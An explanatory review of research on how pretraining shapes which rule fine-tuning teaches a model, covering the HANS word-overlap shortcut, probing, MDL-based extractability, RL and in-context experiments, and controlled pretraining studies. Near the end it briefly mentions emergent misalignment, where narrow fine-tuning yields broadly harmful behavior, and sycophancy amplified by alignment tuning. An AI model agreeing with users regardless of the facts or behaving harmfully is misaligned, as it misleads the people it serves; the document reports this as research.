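# How Pretrained Representations Shape What Fine-Tuning Teaches a Model

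## Why fine-tuning labels do not settle what a model learns

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been pretrained on a much larger, general dataset. A language model, for example, is pretrained to predict the next word of a text or to fill in masked words. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller dataset to adapt the network to one task, such as sorting sentence pairs by their logical relation, or to one kind of behavior, such as refusing harmful requests. Each example in this dataset pairs an input with a label, the output that the developers want. Usually, several rules would produce the same labels on all or nearly all of the examples and differ mainly on inputs that the dataset lacks. The labels therefore do not fully determine which rule the network learns, and much research since 2019 has looked for the other influences in the state of the network after pretraining.

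### What fine-tuning changes

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, which multiply the numbers they receive by large matrices of adjustable numbers called weights. The intermediate numbers that the network computes from an input, called activations, are its representation of that input. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many of the experiments use, has 12 layers in its smaller version, and each layer represents each word or piece of a word as a list of 768 numbers. A feature is a property of the input that a model may detect and base its output on, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not" or who did what to whom. The head is the final layer, which turns the representation into an output such as "yes" or "no".

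Developers can choose how much of a pretrained model to retrain. In linear probing, they freeze every pretrained layer and train only a new head, which can reweigh the existing features but cannot change them. In full fine-tuning, they train all the layers, starting from their pretrained values. The resulting weight update has as many parameters as the model, which is 175 billion for GPT-3 (Hu, Shen et al., *LoRA*, 2021). Full fine-tuning can change features as well as reweigh them, and it can change them for the training inputs but not for other inputs, an effect known as feature distortion.

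Hu and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices, the low-rank adapters, to frozen weights. Take one pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and an input $x$. In place of $W_0x$ the adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

Matrix $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, where the rank $r$ is small, and matrix $B$ expands them into a correction to the output. Only $A$ and $B$, which together form the adapter, change during training. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. For a matrix with $n_{in}$ inputs and $n_{out}$ outputs, the adapter has $r(n_{in}+n_{out})$ trainable numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 and gives 4,096 as a typical matrix width. At those sizes, the adapter has 65,536 numbers and the square matrix it corrects has 16,777,216, or 256 times as many.

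Hu and colleagues added adapters to the larger version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with 355 million weights, and trained only 0.8 million weights. The adapted model averaged 89.0 on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, compared with a published 88.9 for full fine-tuning. They hypothesize that the change a task requires has a low "intrinsic rank". If they are right, a fine-tuned model relies mostly on features from pretraining, and it matters a good deal which of those features fine-tuning puts to use.

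### One dataset, two rules

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. MNLI, a standard dataset for it, has 392,702 training pairs, each labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Of these, 2,158 were labeled "entailment" and 261 were not, so always guessing "entailment" for such pairs would be right 89% of the time.

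Two rules therefore do well on the pairs with full word overlap. One compares the meanings of the sentences, and the other outputs "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. Here meaning is the target feature, which determines the label, and word overlap is a spurious feature, which only correlates with the label in training.

The 261 exceptions are disambiguating examples. The two features predict different labels for them, so the actual label shows which feature counts. But a model can keep the shortcut and still fit nearly all the training data. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), and a model can handle those by learning a second shortcut, which is that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction. The other 128 pairs make up about 0.03% of the training set, so getting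 them all wrong would barely lower a model's training accuracy.

To find out which rule models had learned, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 new pairs generated from templates so that shortcuts of this kind fail on half of them. HANS is an out-of-distribution test because its inputs differ systematically from the training inputs, whereas the ordinary MNLI test set is in-distribution. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test. It scored 16% on the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, where chance is 50%, and 0% on pairs that merely swap subject and object. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the error, in which the model treats "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer". The pairs are not unreasonably hard, since three linguists averaged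 97% on a sample. Crowd workers averaged 76% and did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" or not.

BERT's outputs mostly followed the word-overlap shortcut on pairs where the two rules give different answers, but this does not show that it learned only word overlap. Its accuracy on those pairs was above zero, at 16%. Only about 0.6% of the training pairs have full overlap, so the model must also handle the rest in some other way.

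### Representing a feature and using it

Oddly, BERT's representations contain the information that the better rule requires. To tell the lawyer's sentence from the judge's, a model needs semantic roles, which here means who followed whom. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) tested for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained on a frozen model's representations. The probe received only the vectors for the words in question, such as a verb and one of its arguments, and predicted the role. On the smaller BERT, it reached an F1 of 91.3 for semantic roles overall and 93.6 for core roles such as agent and patient. F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100.

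Those figures need a little discounting, because the same probe scored 75.4 when Tenney and colleagues gave it word vectors that carried no information about the surrounding sentence. Many roles are easy to guess from the words alone. That guessing cannot help with a swapped pair, where the words are identical, so the relevant part of the score is the gain from context, about 16 points overall and 19 on core roles. The gain is still large, which raises the question Lovering and colleagues ask: why would a model settle on the weaker feature when it represents both and the training data justify both?

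McCoy and colleagues think fine-tuning probably did not erase the information, since MNLI is tiny beside BERT's pretraining corpus, but they did not measure this. The limits of probing suggest instead that the model may not use information it still has. A probe trains on labeled examples of semantic roles, so a high score means that training aimed at roles can recover them. Training on MNLI rewards whatever lowers the error on entailment labels. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) caution in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used." Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, likewise distinguish extracting a linguistic feature from having a bias toward using it. A model must be able to extract a feature to have that bias, but being able to extract it does not guarantee the bias.

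### Where the preference comes from

Warstadt and colleagues note that any finite set of training examples is consistent with infinitely many rules. A learner's inductive bias is its preference among these rules. It can come from the network's architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) or the initial weights.

The other models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI show the effect of architecture. Besides full word overlap, they tested two narrower shortcuts. One assumes that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words, and the other that it entails any complete grammatical unit within it. The table gives accuracy on the HANS pairs where each shortcut fails.

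| Model | How it handles a sentence | MNLI test | Word overlap | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | as a bag of words, without order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | word by word, in sequence | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | by combining phrases along a parse tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | with attention, after pretraining | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the tests for both narrower shortcuts, though it was trained on the same labels and had the lowest score on the ordinary test. An architecture can also make a rule impossible to learn. DA cannot use word order, so no number of labels could teach it to tell a sentence from another with the same words in a different order.

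The optimizer's contribution is harder to see, and none of these comparisons isolates it. Training lowers the error in small steps and stops when the error is low. In a large network, a vast number of weight settings give an equally low error, and training is more likely to reach some of them than others. This tendency is called implicit regularization. Lovering and colleagues also cite Mangalam and Prabhu, who found that networks learn the examples simple models can handle before they learn harder ones.

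The remaining candidate is the starting point, meaning the weights that pretraining produced. Warstadt and colleagues describe pretraining as adjusting the weights so that the model searches more effectively during later training than a network with random weights would. BERT scored 16% on word overlap, while the other models scored 1% or 2%. This fits their account, but BERT differs from the other models in architecture as well as pretraining, and McCoy and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two. A clean test has to hold the architecture, the optimizer and the labels fixed and vary only the pretraining.

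The pretrained starting point may let a model adopt some features more easily than others, so that fine-tuning needs fewer disambiguating examples before the model bases its output on them. This claim needs testing. Lovering and colleagues link this ease to extractability, which is how little data and training a model needs to detect a feature from its current state. On this view, BERT could represent semantic roles and still not use them, because word overlap was easier to detect and the MNLI labels gave almost no training signal favoring semantic roles over it.

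### What more labels can do

The labels still matter. McCoy and colleagues retrained their models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates, which made the training set about 8% larger. BERT went from failing most of the adversarial pairs to essentially 100% on all of HANS, while its score on the ordinary test barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. DA, which cannot represent word order, reached only 26% on the word-overlap pairs.

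To check whether BERT had simply memorized the templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment several times, each time withholding six of the thirty. BERT got all the subject-object swaps right even when those templates were withheld. But when the passives whose correct label is "entailment" were left out, it scored 0% on them. McCoy and colleagues suspect that it had learned from the remaining passives that a passive premise always means "non-entailment". When they left out the non-entailed passives instead, BERT scored 0% on those. The extra labels contradicted the word-overlap shortcut, but they allowed a new shortcut that fit them just as well.

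The additional training helped unevenly on sentences from outside the templates. A separate dataset of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog") also contains pairs with full word overlap and no entailment. The training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on the short pairs, but only from 26% to 33% on the long ones.

McCoy and colleagues added their 30,000 pairs all at once and left open how many a model needs before it drops a shortcut. If pretraining determines how much evidence a model needs to learn a feature, that number will vary with the feature and the pretrained model. A handful of disambiguating examples should be enough when pretraining has made the target feature easy to detect, but thousands may fail when it has not.

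## Experiments with ambiguous labels: extractability predicts which feature is adopted

By adding 30,000 pairs to MNLI, McCoy and colleagues showed that enough labels can move a model away from a shortcut. Lovering and colleagues wanted to predict how many labels that takes. They hypothesized that a model's use of the target feature depends on how easily it can detect that feature relative to the spurious one, and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut. They couldn't control either quantity in MNLI, so they built datasets that let them control both.

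### Four kinds of example

A target feature and a spurious feature can each be present or absent, so every input falls into one of four groups. The illustration below uses one of the tasks, with its sequences shortened to four numbers. The target feature is present when the first number equals the last, and the spurious feature is present when the number 2 appears in the sequence.

| Group | Example | Correct label | Label from the rule "contains a 2" | Share of the training set |
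|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 4 2 7 | 1 | 1 | large |
| Neither | 7 4 3 5 | 0 | 0 | large |
| Spurious-only | 7 4 2 5 | 0 | 1 | varies from 0 to 50% |
| Target-only | 7 4 3 7 | 1 | 0 | none |

If a training set contains only "both" and "neither" examples, the two rules fit it equally well. Spurious-only examples distinguish the rules, and their share of the training set, $|D_{s\text{-only}}|/|D|$, is the spurious-only rate. A model that follows the shortcut will get all new spurious-only examples wrong, so the error on these examples after training shows whether it does.

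Lovering and colleagues deliberately kept target-only examples out of training, because real datasets always contain cues that accompany the right answer, and the usual remedy is to add examples that contradict the cue. As a result, a third rule, "answer 1 when both features are present", fits the "both", "neither" and spurious-only groups perfectly at any spurious-only rate. Only a test on target-only examples can distinguish it from the target rule.

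### Counting the bits a feature costs

Comparing features by extractability requires a measure of how hard each one is to detect. Probe accuracy is a poor measure because a strong enough probe can score highly by memorizing. Voita and Titov (2020) demonstrated this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech and another to predict a tag they had randomly assigned to each word. On the lowest layer, the probe for random tags was more accurate, at 96.3% against 93.7%.

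Their alternative is to count bits. Suppose Alice has a list of inputs with their labels, and Bob has only the inputs. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that gives the correct label probability $p$, an ideal code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on it. A coin-flip guess between two labels costs 1 bit, and a prediction at 0.99 costs about 0.014. Bob does not have a trained model, however, so the two of them train one as they go. Alice sends a first block of labels at full price. Both then train the same probe on that block, starting from the same random seed, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. The total is the prequential, or online, codelength:

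$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ the number of blocks, $t_i$ the number of labels Bob has after block $i$, and $\theta_i$ the probe's weights after training on those $t_i$ labels. This is the minimum description length (MDL) reported in the experiments.

In a small hypothetical example, Alice sends eight yes-or-no labels in blocks of 2, 2 and 4. For an easy feature, the probe gives the correct label probability 0.9 after the first block and 0.99 after the second. For a hard feature, those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6.

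| Block | Labels | Easy feature (bits) | Hard feature (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2.00 | 2 × 1 = 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 × 0.152 = 0.30 | 2 × 1 = 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 × 0.0145 = 0.06 | 4 × 0.737 = 2.95 |
| Total | 8 | 2.4 | 6.9 |

Without any learning, encoding the eight labels would take 8 bits. The easy feature's labels take only 2.4 bits, and the hard feature's labels take 6.9. If the easy feature is spurious and the hard one is the target, MDL(s)/MDL(t) is 2.4/6.9, or 0.34. Lovering and colleagues use this ratio to measure the target's relative extractability. A ratio above 1 means the target is the easier feature.

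Most of the codelength accumulates early, while the probe still has little data, so two features can end at the same accuracy with very different codelengths. On ELMo's middle layer, probes reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to encode and the random ones took 515. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly, and its results agreed with those of the online code. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Blier and Ollivier found in 2018 that the variational code often overstates the true codelength and that the online code gives tighter estimates.

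### Number sequences

In the simplest test, Lovering and colleagues trained a small LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on sequences of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, while the target feature changed across runs. They began with 200,000 training sequences, half with both features and half with neither, then replaced 0, 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of them with sequences that had only the spurious feature.

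| Target feature | MDL of the target (kilobits) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 176 | 0.002 |
| Some two neighboring numbers are equal | 242 | 0.001 |
| The first number equals the last | 398 | 0.001 |

The spurious feature had a description length of only about 0.4 kilobits. When the target was the presence of a 1, the network reached zero error at a spurious-only rate of 0.1%, or 200 sequences in 200,000. When the target was that the first number equals the last, the network did not adopt the target feature even when a large part of the training set contradicted the shortcut. All the networks learned to answer correctly on "both" examples, where the shortcut also gives the right answer.

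The two largest MDL values, 242 and 398 kilobits, exceed the 200 kilobits needed to send 200,000 yes-or-no labels with no learning at all. Lovering and colleagues traced this to overfitting. A probe that has seen only a few hundred labels makes confident wrong predictions, and each of those labels takes extra bits to send (3.3 bits if the probe gave the correct label probability 0.1). Both features are clearly hard to extract, but the difference between 242 and 398 depends partly on how badly the probe overfitted.

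This network also had no pretraining, so its differences in extractability came from the architecture and from what an LSTM learns quickly from a random start. The experiment supports a link, in an isolated setting, between how easily a feature is detected and whether the network adopts it. It leaves open whether pretraining can make a feature easier to detect.

### Twenty grammar tasks

For pretrained language models, the task was to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The target feature was whether a sentence obeys one of three rules. A verb must agree with its subject. Words like "ever" need a suitable context such as a negation, so "no girl ever played" is grammatical and "a girl ever played" is not. A verb that needs an object can lack one only in certain constructions, so "I know what you recognized" is grammatical and "I know that you recognized" is not. Lovering and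 colleagues created 20 datasets by pairing these rules with shallow cues, including sentence length, the presence of particular words, verb tense, and whether a noun is singular.

In one of them, grammatical training sentences always have a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" belongs to the "both" group, since the verb agrees with "teachers" and the noun before it is singular. Changing "wound" to "wounds" produces a spurious-only example, because the noun before the verb is still singular but the sentence is now ungrammatical.

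They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5 (a Google model trained to produce text from text), GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model) and an LSTM on top of GloVe, a set of word vectors that do not change with the surrounding sentence. Each run began from 2,000 sentences, so a spurious-only rate of 0.1% meant two sentences. They used the same seven rates as before, with three random seeds. For each model and dataset, they recorded the lowest rate at which the model's F-score on the test set exceeded 0.99. This rate measures how much evidence the model needed before it adopted the target feature.

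The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the evidence needed and several measures of extractability. The correlation is −1 when one ranking exactly reverses the other. The last column replaces MDL with a related measure, the area under the validation loss curve.

| Model | MDL of target alone | MDL of spurious feature alone | Ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Ratio of loss-curve areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
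| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 | −0.64 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.72 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| GloVe with LSTM | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 | 0.02 |

The ratio correlates negatively with the evidence needed for all five models, as the hypothesis predicts. In the pairs where the target was the easier feature, the models learned the target rule even at a spurious-only rate of zero, where the two features always occurred together and so the training data did not favor the target rule.

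Lovering and colleagues argue that fine-tuning may not have the desired effect if pretraining has not made the necessary feature easy enough to extract, even though developers generally expect fine-tuning to teach a model new features for the task. BERT and T5 could learn each of the 20 target features when trained on it in isolation, but an easier feature could still keep the models from using it. Lovering and colleagues propose that a representation encodes a feature well enough when the model can access it as readily as the surface features of the text.

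### How much the correlations establish

With only 20 data points, a rank correlation must exceed roughly 0.45 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so GPT-2's −0.50 only just passes. The points are also not independent, since they come from three grammar rules and a handful of recurring cues, and the evidence needed can take only seven values. The GloVe model learned just 11 of the 20 target features in isolation, and its correlation disappears when loss-curve area replaces MDL. The correlations for the four pretrained transformers remain, between −0.56 and −0.81, so their result does not depend on the details of the MDL coding scheme.

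The first two columns of correlations qualify the main result. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the target feature's extractability predicts almost nothing, and the spurious feature's extractability alone predicts nearly as well as the ratio. The amount of evidence these two models needed therefore depended mainly on how easy the spurious feature was to extract. The target's extractability adds some predictive power for BERT and a good deal for T5.

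A more serious worry is that the way Lovering and colleagues measured the target's MDL makes their correlation partly circular. Target-only sentences are hard to write in natural language, so they trained a classifier to tell spurious-only examples from "both" examples. Spurious-only examples teach the model this same distinction during fine-tuning. The codelength and the fine-tuning result therefore both reflect how many such examples the model needs to learn it.

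They checked the substitution on the number sequences, where target-only examples are easy to produce. The direct method, which compares target-only examples with "neither" examples, ranked the four features in the same order as the indirect method, though it gave 607 kilobits for the hardest feature instead of 398. The check shows that the indirect method measures the intended feature, but it does not address the overlap with fine-tuning.

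The results offer two better replies. First, the spurious feature's MDL comes from separating spurious-only examples from "neither" examples. Both groups carry the label 0 in fine-tuning, so the overlap cannot explain why the spurious feature's MDL alone correlates at −0.71 for BERT and −0.73 for RoBERTa. The overlap affects the target's MDL, which is the weaker predictor. Second, in the runs at a rate of zero, the fine-tuning data contained no spurious-only examples, so a model that still adopted the target feature cannot have learned to do so from them.

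Lovering and colleagues also differed from Voita and Titov in letting every layer of the model change while measuring MDL. Their MDL therefore reflects how quickly the whole network can learn to detect a feature, including by changing its representations. That makes it a fair predictor for full fine-tuning but weaker evidence of what the pretrained representation already contains, since a probe trained on the frozen model might rank the same features differently.

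The grammar tasks had no test sentences that followed the rule but lacked the cue, so a model that answered "grammatical" only when both were present would pass every test. The evidence needed therefore marks the point at which a model starts to use the target feature, but the model might still require the cue.

Lovering and colleagues state that they have not shown a causal relationship. The cues that are easy to detect could be hard to dislodge because they differ from the others in some other way. They suggest first training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, to make syntactic features more extractable, and then testing whether it needs less evidence. Warstadt and colleagues came closer to such a test at about the same time by varying how much text a model had seen in pretraining.

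### Whether probes measure a bias

The experiments use a probe to predict behavior, but researchers disagree about what probes measure. Some experimental evidence supports the caution that a model may not use the information a probe can recover. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cites work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed particular linguistic information from a model's activations.

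*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) compares three models fine-tuned to recognize an author's style from the same kind of pretrained backbone. One way of scoring the similarity of two texts performed four times as well as another, but linear probes recovered stylistic features, such as word length and punctuation density, equally well at the same layers in all three models. Pretraining had already made the features readable, and the models differed in how they used them. The training objective can thus change what a model uses without changing extractability, at least by this measure. Lovering and colleagues held the objective fixed, so their correlations don't cover such cases.

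Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, take the opposite line to the skeptics. Measuring inductive bias, they argue, is what probing should be for. They treat a representation and a probe together as one model of the labels, and ask how probable that model makes the labels before it has seen any of them:

$$p(\pi\mid h,P)=\int p(\pi\mid f)\,p(f\mid h,P)\,df.$$

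Here $\pi$ stands for the labels, $h$ for the representations, $f$ for the probe's outputs and $P$ for a family of probes with a prior probability for each probe. This quantity is the Bayesian evidence. A family that is too simple cannot produce the labels, and one that is too flexible spreads its probability over many other labelings, so both have low evidence. The inductive bias of a representation is the highest evidence that any family of probes achieves with it.

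The link to MDL follows from the chain rule of probability, which makes the log evidence the sum of each label's log-probability given the labels before it. The negative of this sum is the length of an online code that sends one label per block.

In tests of this measure on 28 tasks, linear probes were seldom the best choice for tasks about single words or pairs of words, so a linear probe's accuracy is a doubtful guide to how easily a feature can be extracted. fastText, an older method that builds fixed word vectors from pieces of words, had a better inductive bias than BERT for tense and for every single-word task in Turkish, a language that expresses much of its grammar through suffixes. Extractability therefore depends on both the feature and the model, and a newer or stronger model does not make every feature easier to extract.

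The choice of probe also affects results on the grammar tasks. Lovering and colleagues gave T5 a linear head and the other transformers a small neural one, and T5 needed more evidence than the rest. They suspect this is because T5 was not pretrained with such a head, and they warn against comparing models on the absolute numbers. Comparing two features within one model is safer, because both go through the same head. Results also depend on which activations the probe reads. *Where meaning lives* (2026) covers 58 features of word meaning in ten models. It found that the layer where a feature was easiest to decode depended heavily on how the researchers extracted the word's vector, and was never the last layer. A probe on the last layer of a frozen model would have missed the layer where each feature was easiest to decode. This supports Lovering and colleagues' decision to train with nothing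 frozen, which gives the classifier some access to earlier layers.

Immer and colleagues, who comment on the Lovering experiments, use a method that integrates over all the features a representation offers and makes no assumption about which are spurious. A representation could therefore score well on MNLI because it makes word overlap easy to detect. Predicting which of two rules a model will adopt requires naming both features and measuring them separately, as Lovering and colleagues did. This requirement limits when such predictions are possible. In emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behavior, nobody had listed the candidate rules in advance.

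### Reinforcement learning

Developers train most assistants partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text, receives a score and adjusts toward higher scores. Because there are no labels to fit, it was unclear whether the same bias would appear. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested this by applying the same design to GPT-2 trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm).

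They took film reviews from the IMDb site and altered their openings to carry a target and a spurious feature. In one task the prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the target feature was a rating above six. The spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating. GPT-2 had to continue the text in a positive tone when the target feature was present and in a negative tone when it was absent. A separate sentiment classifier $\mathcal{M}$ supplied the reward for a prompt $x$ and continuation $y$:

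$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}\mathcal{M}(x+y) & \text{if the target feature is present}\\ -\mathcal{M}(x+y) & \text{if it is absent,}\end{cases}$$

where $x+y$ is the two texts joined together. They rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1.

When training included no spurious-only prompts, the average reward on spurious-only and target-only test prompts rose with the relative extractability of the target. Tasks with less extractable targets also needed more spurious-only prompts in training to earn a high reward on spurious-only test prompts. The tasks with the easiest targets earned a high reward whatever the rate of these prompts in training, while a task built on the words "film" and "movie" needed a rate of 0.01, the rating task needed 0.05, and a task about counting blank spaces needed 0.5.

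Unlike the grammar tasks, these experiments included target-only test prompts, with mixed results. In the rating task, more spurious-only evidence also raised the reward on target-only prompts, so the model had apparently learned that the rating alone counts. In most of the other tasks, the reward on target-only prompts did not rise. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to handle separately each of the three groups it had seen. A rule that requires both features would produce the same result, and spurious-only examples cannot rule it out, however many are included.

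In the blank-space task, the reward on "both" prompts also dropped sharply at a high spurious-only rate. Cruz and colleagues think that the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. This is plausible because, at a rate of 0.5, only a quarter of the training prompts call for positive text, so a model that cannot detect the target feature does well on the other three quarters by always writing negative text. Lovering and colleagues had seen a similar but much smaller rise in error. Adding counterexamples to a shortcut can thus remove the incentive to learn a hard feature when the counterexamples leave too few examples that require it.

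Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the trained model failed to earn a high reward on "neither" prompts. They defend this as ordinary practice, since developers do not deploy a model that training has made worse. The correlation therefore describes only the runs that succeeded, and if training fails more often when the target is hard, the discarded runs would not be a random sample. Each task also had only one spurious feature, and the reward came from a sentiment classifier instead of human judgments. Results were similar with the large version of GPT-2, which has 774 million weights, far fewer than the models that companies deploy in 2026.

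### In-context learning and larger models

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. This lets researchers run the ambiguous-label test on models too big for them to fine-tune. Because the model's weights don't change, any preference between two rules that fit the examples equally well must come from earlier training or from the architecture.

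Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, then tested them on 1,200 examples where the features predicted different labels. One prompt labeled positive film reviews 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could mean sentiment or topic. Both versions strongly favored sentiment over length, punctuation or topic. On MNLI, the base model tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, as BERT had after fine-tuning, while the version with instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests) favored entailment. The two versions also differ in pretraining data, so the difference in their behavior can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone.

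Averaged over the tasks other than sentiment, the base model followed the dataset's intended feature on 39.5% of disambiguating tests. Adding examples to the prompt that settled the ambiguity raised this by 12.9 points. Adding short explanations of each label raised it by 14.4 points, while an instruction that named the feature raised it by only 1.6. Neither instructions nor disambiguating examples could get the instruction-tuned model to use punctuation instead of sentiment. The pattern resembles what Lovering and colleagues found, in that a strong prior preference takes more evidence to overcome. But Si and colleagues did not measure extractability, so we can't tell from their results whether it explains which feature the model used.

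A bias that a model shows in context does not necessarily carry over to fine-tuning. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that, on matched data, in-context learning can generalize more flexibly than fine-tuning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion weights, which had to learn artificial languages from up to 1,024 sample strings. The languages were new, so they could not have appeared in the pretraining data. To compare the biases, they correlated the probabilities that models assigned to strings under each method. The correlation was high while the models had only partly learned a language under both methods, and it fell as the number of examples grew.

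That result makes it harder to judge how much evidence a model needs, because in-context tests use only a few examples, where the two kinds of learning look alike, while fine-tuning datasets often contain thousands. Ghosh and colleagues also found that models of different sizes converged to similar performance after fine-tuning, whereas their in-context performance varied widely. With enough examples of a simple enough rule, differences between pretrained starting points seem to matter less for how well the model learns the task. But the languages contained no shortcut that competed with the grammar, so we can't tell from these experiments which of two competing rules a model would adopt.

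No study appears to have directly repeated the Lovering design on recent large models, with MDL for both features and a controlled rate of counterexamples. *UNMASK* (2026) addresses part of this by testing which shortcuts classifiers trained on MNLI rely on. Three forms of word overlap had the largest effects, at 11 to 15 percentage points. They are looser than the full overlap that McCoy and colleagues studied and cover between 26% and 89% of the training examples, so a model has far more chances to learn from them. Two architectures shared six of the shortcuts, and only BERT relied on three others tied to contradiction. Since the labels were the same, this difference came from the models and could be due to their pretraining or their architecture.

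Fine-tuning can also strengthen a cue that the model was already using. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025), large language models were right more often when word frequency pointed to the correct answer than when it did not. Versions fine-tuned on inference data showed this pattern more strongly than the standard models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) suggests something similar about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. Pretraining may let a model register a cue, such as the user's stated opinion, and alignment tuning (later training to make the model helpful and safe) may then amplify the cue's influence on the answer. This is close to the extractability hypothesis, with reinforcement and preference data in place of grammar labels, but the evidence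 comes from comparing finished models. The study leaves controlled fine-tuning experiments to future work.

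## Experiments that change the pretraining and keep the fine-tuning fixed

The correlations that Lovering and colleagues found don't show whether pretraining causes a model to prefer one rule over another. To test this, Warstadt and colleagues pretrained versions of RoBERTa on different amounts of text, fine-tuned every version on the same data, and recorded which rule each one learned.

### Twenty ambiguous tasks and five amounts of text

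They built training sets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, each combining English Wikipedia and self-published books in about the same proportions. For each set they pretrained 25 models with different settings (10 for the largest set) and kept the three models of equal size that best predicted missing words in held-out text. They also used the public version of RoBERTa, pretrained on roughly 30 billion words, for a total of 13 models.

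In each fine-tuning task, the model had to give a sentence a yes-or-no label. The label depended on one of four linguistic features:

- whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb
- whether it has an adjective
- whether its main verb ends in "ing" (true of "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not of "Cats who are eating mice purr")
- whether it uses the control construction, as in "Sue is eager to sleep", where Sue is the one who is eager. "Sue is likely to sleep" looks the same but has a different structure.

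Warstadt and colleagues created 20 tasks by pairing each of these with five surface features: whether the sentence begins with "the", whether it contains "the", whether "the" comes before "a", whether the sentence exceeds a certain length, and whether it is in title case. In one task, every training sentence whose main verb ends in "ing" also contains "the", and no other training sentence does. A model can fit those labels by checking the main verb's ending or by checking for "the".

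They then replaced 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 1% of the training sentences with disambiguating examples (0.1% is 10 sentences in 10,000). Some of these examples had only the surface feature, and others had only the linguistic feature. The grammar tasks of Lovering and colleagues had no examples with only the linguistic feature.

The two features disagreed in every test sentence, and the correct label followed the linguistic one. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, and where a feature depended on particular words, such as irregular verbs, the test used words that were absent from training. Warstadt and colleagues scored each model by the Matthews correlation between its answers and the correct labels, which they call the linguistic bias score (LBS):

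$$\text{LBS}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

Here $TP$ and $TN$ count the correct "yes" and "no" answers, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the wrong ones. A model that always follows the linguistic feature scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores −1. If a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often on a balanced test, the score is twice its accuracy minus 1, so 75% accuracy gives 0.5. A score near 0 means the model follows neither feature consistently.

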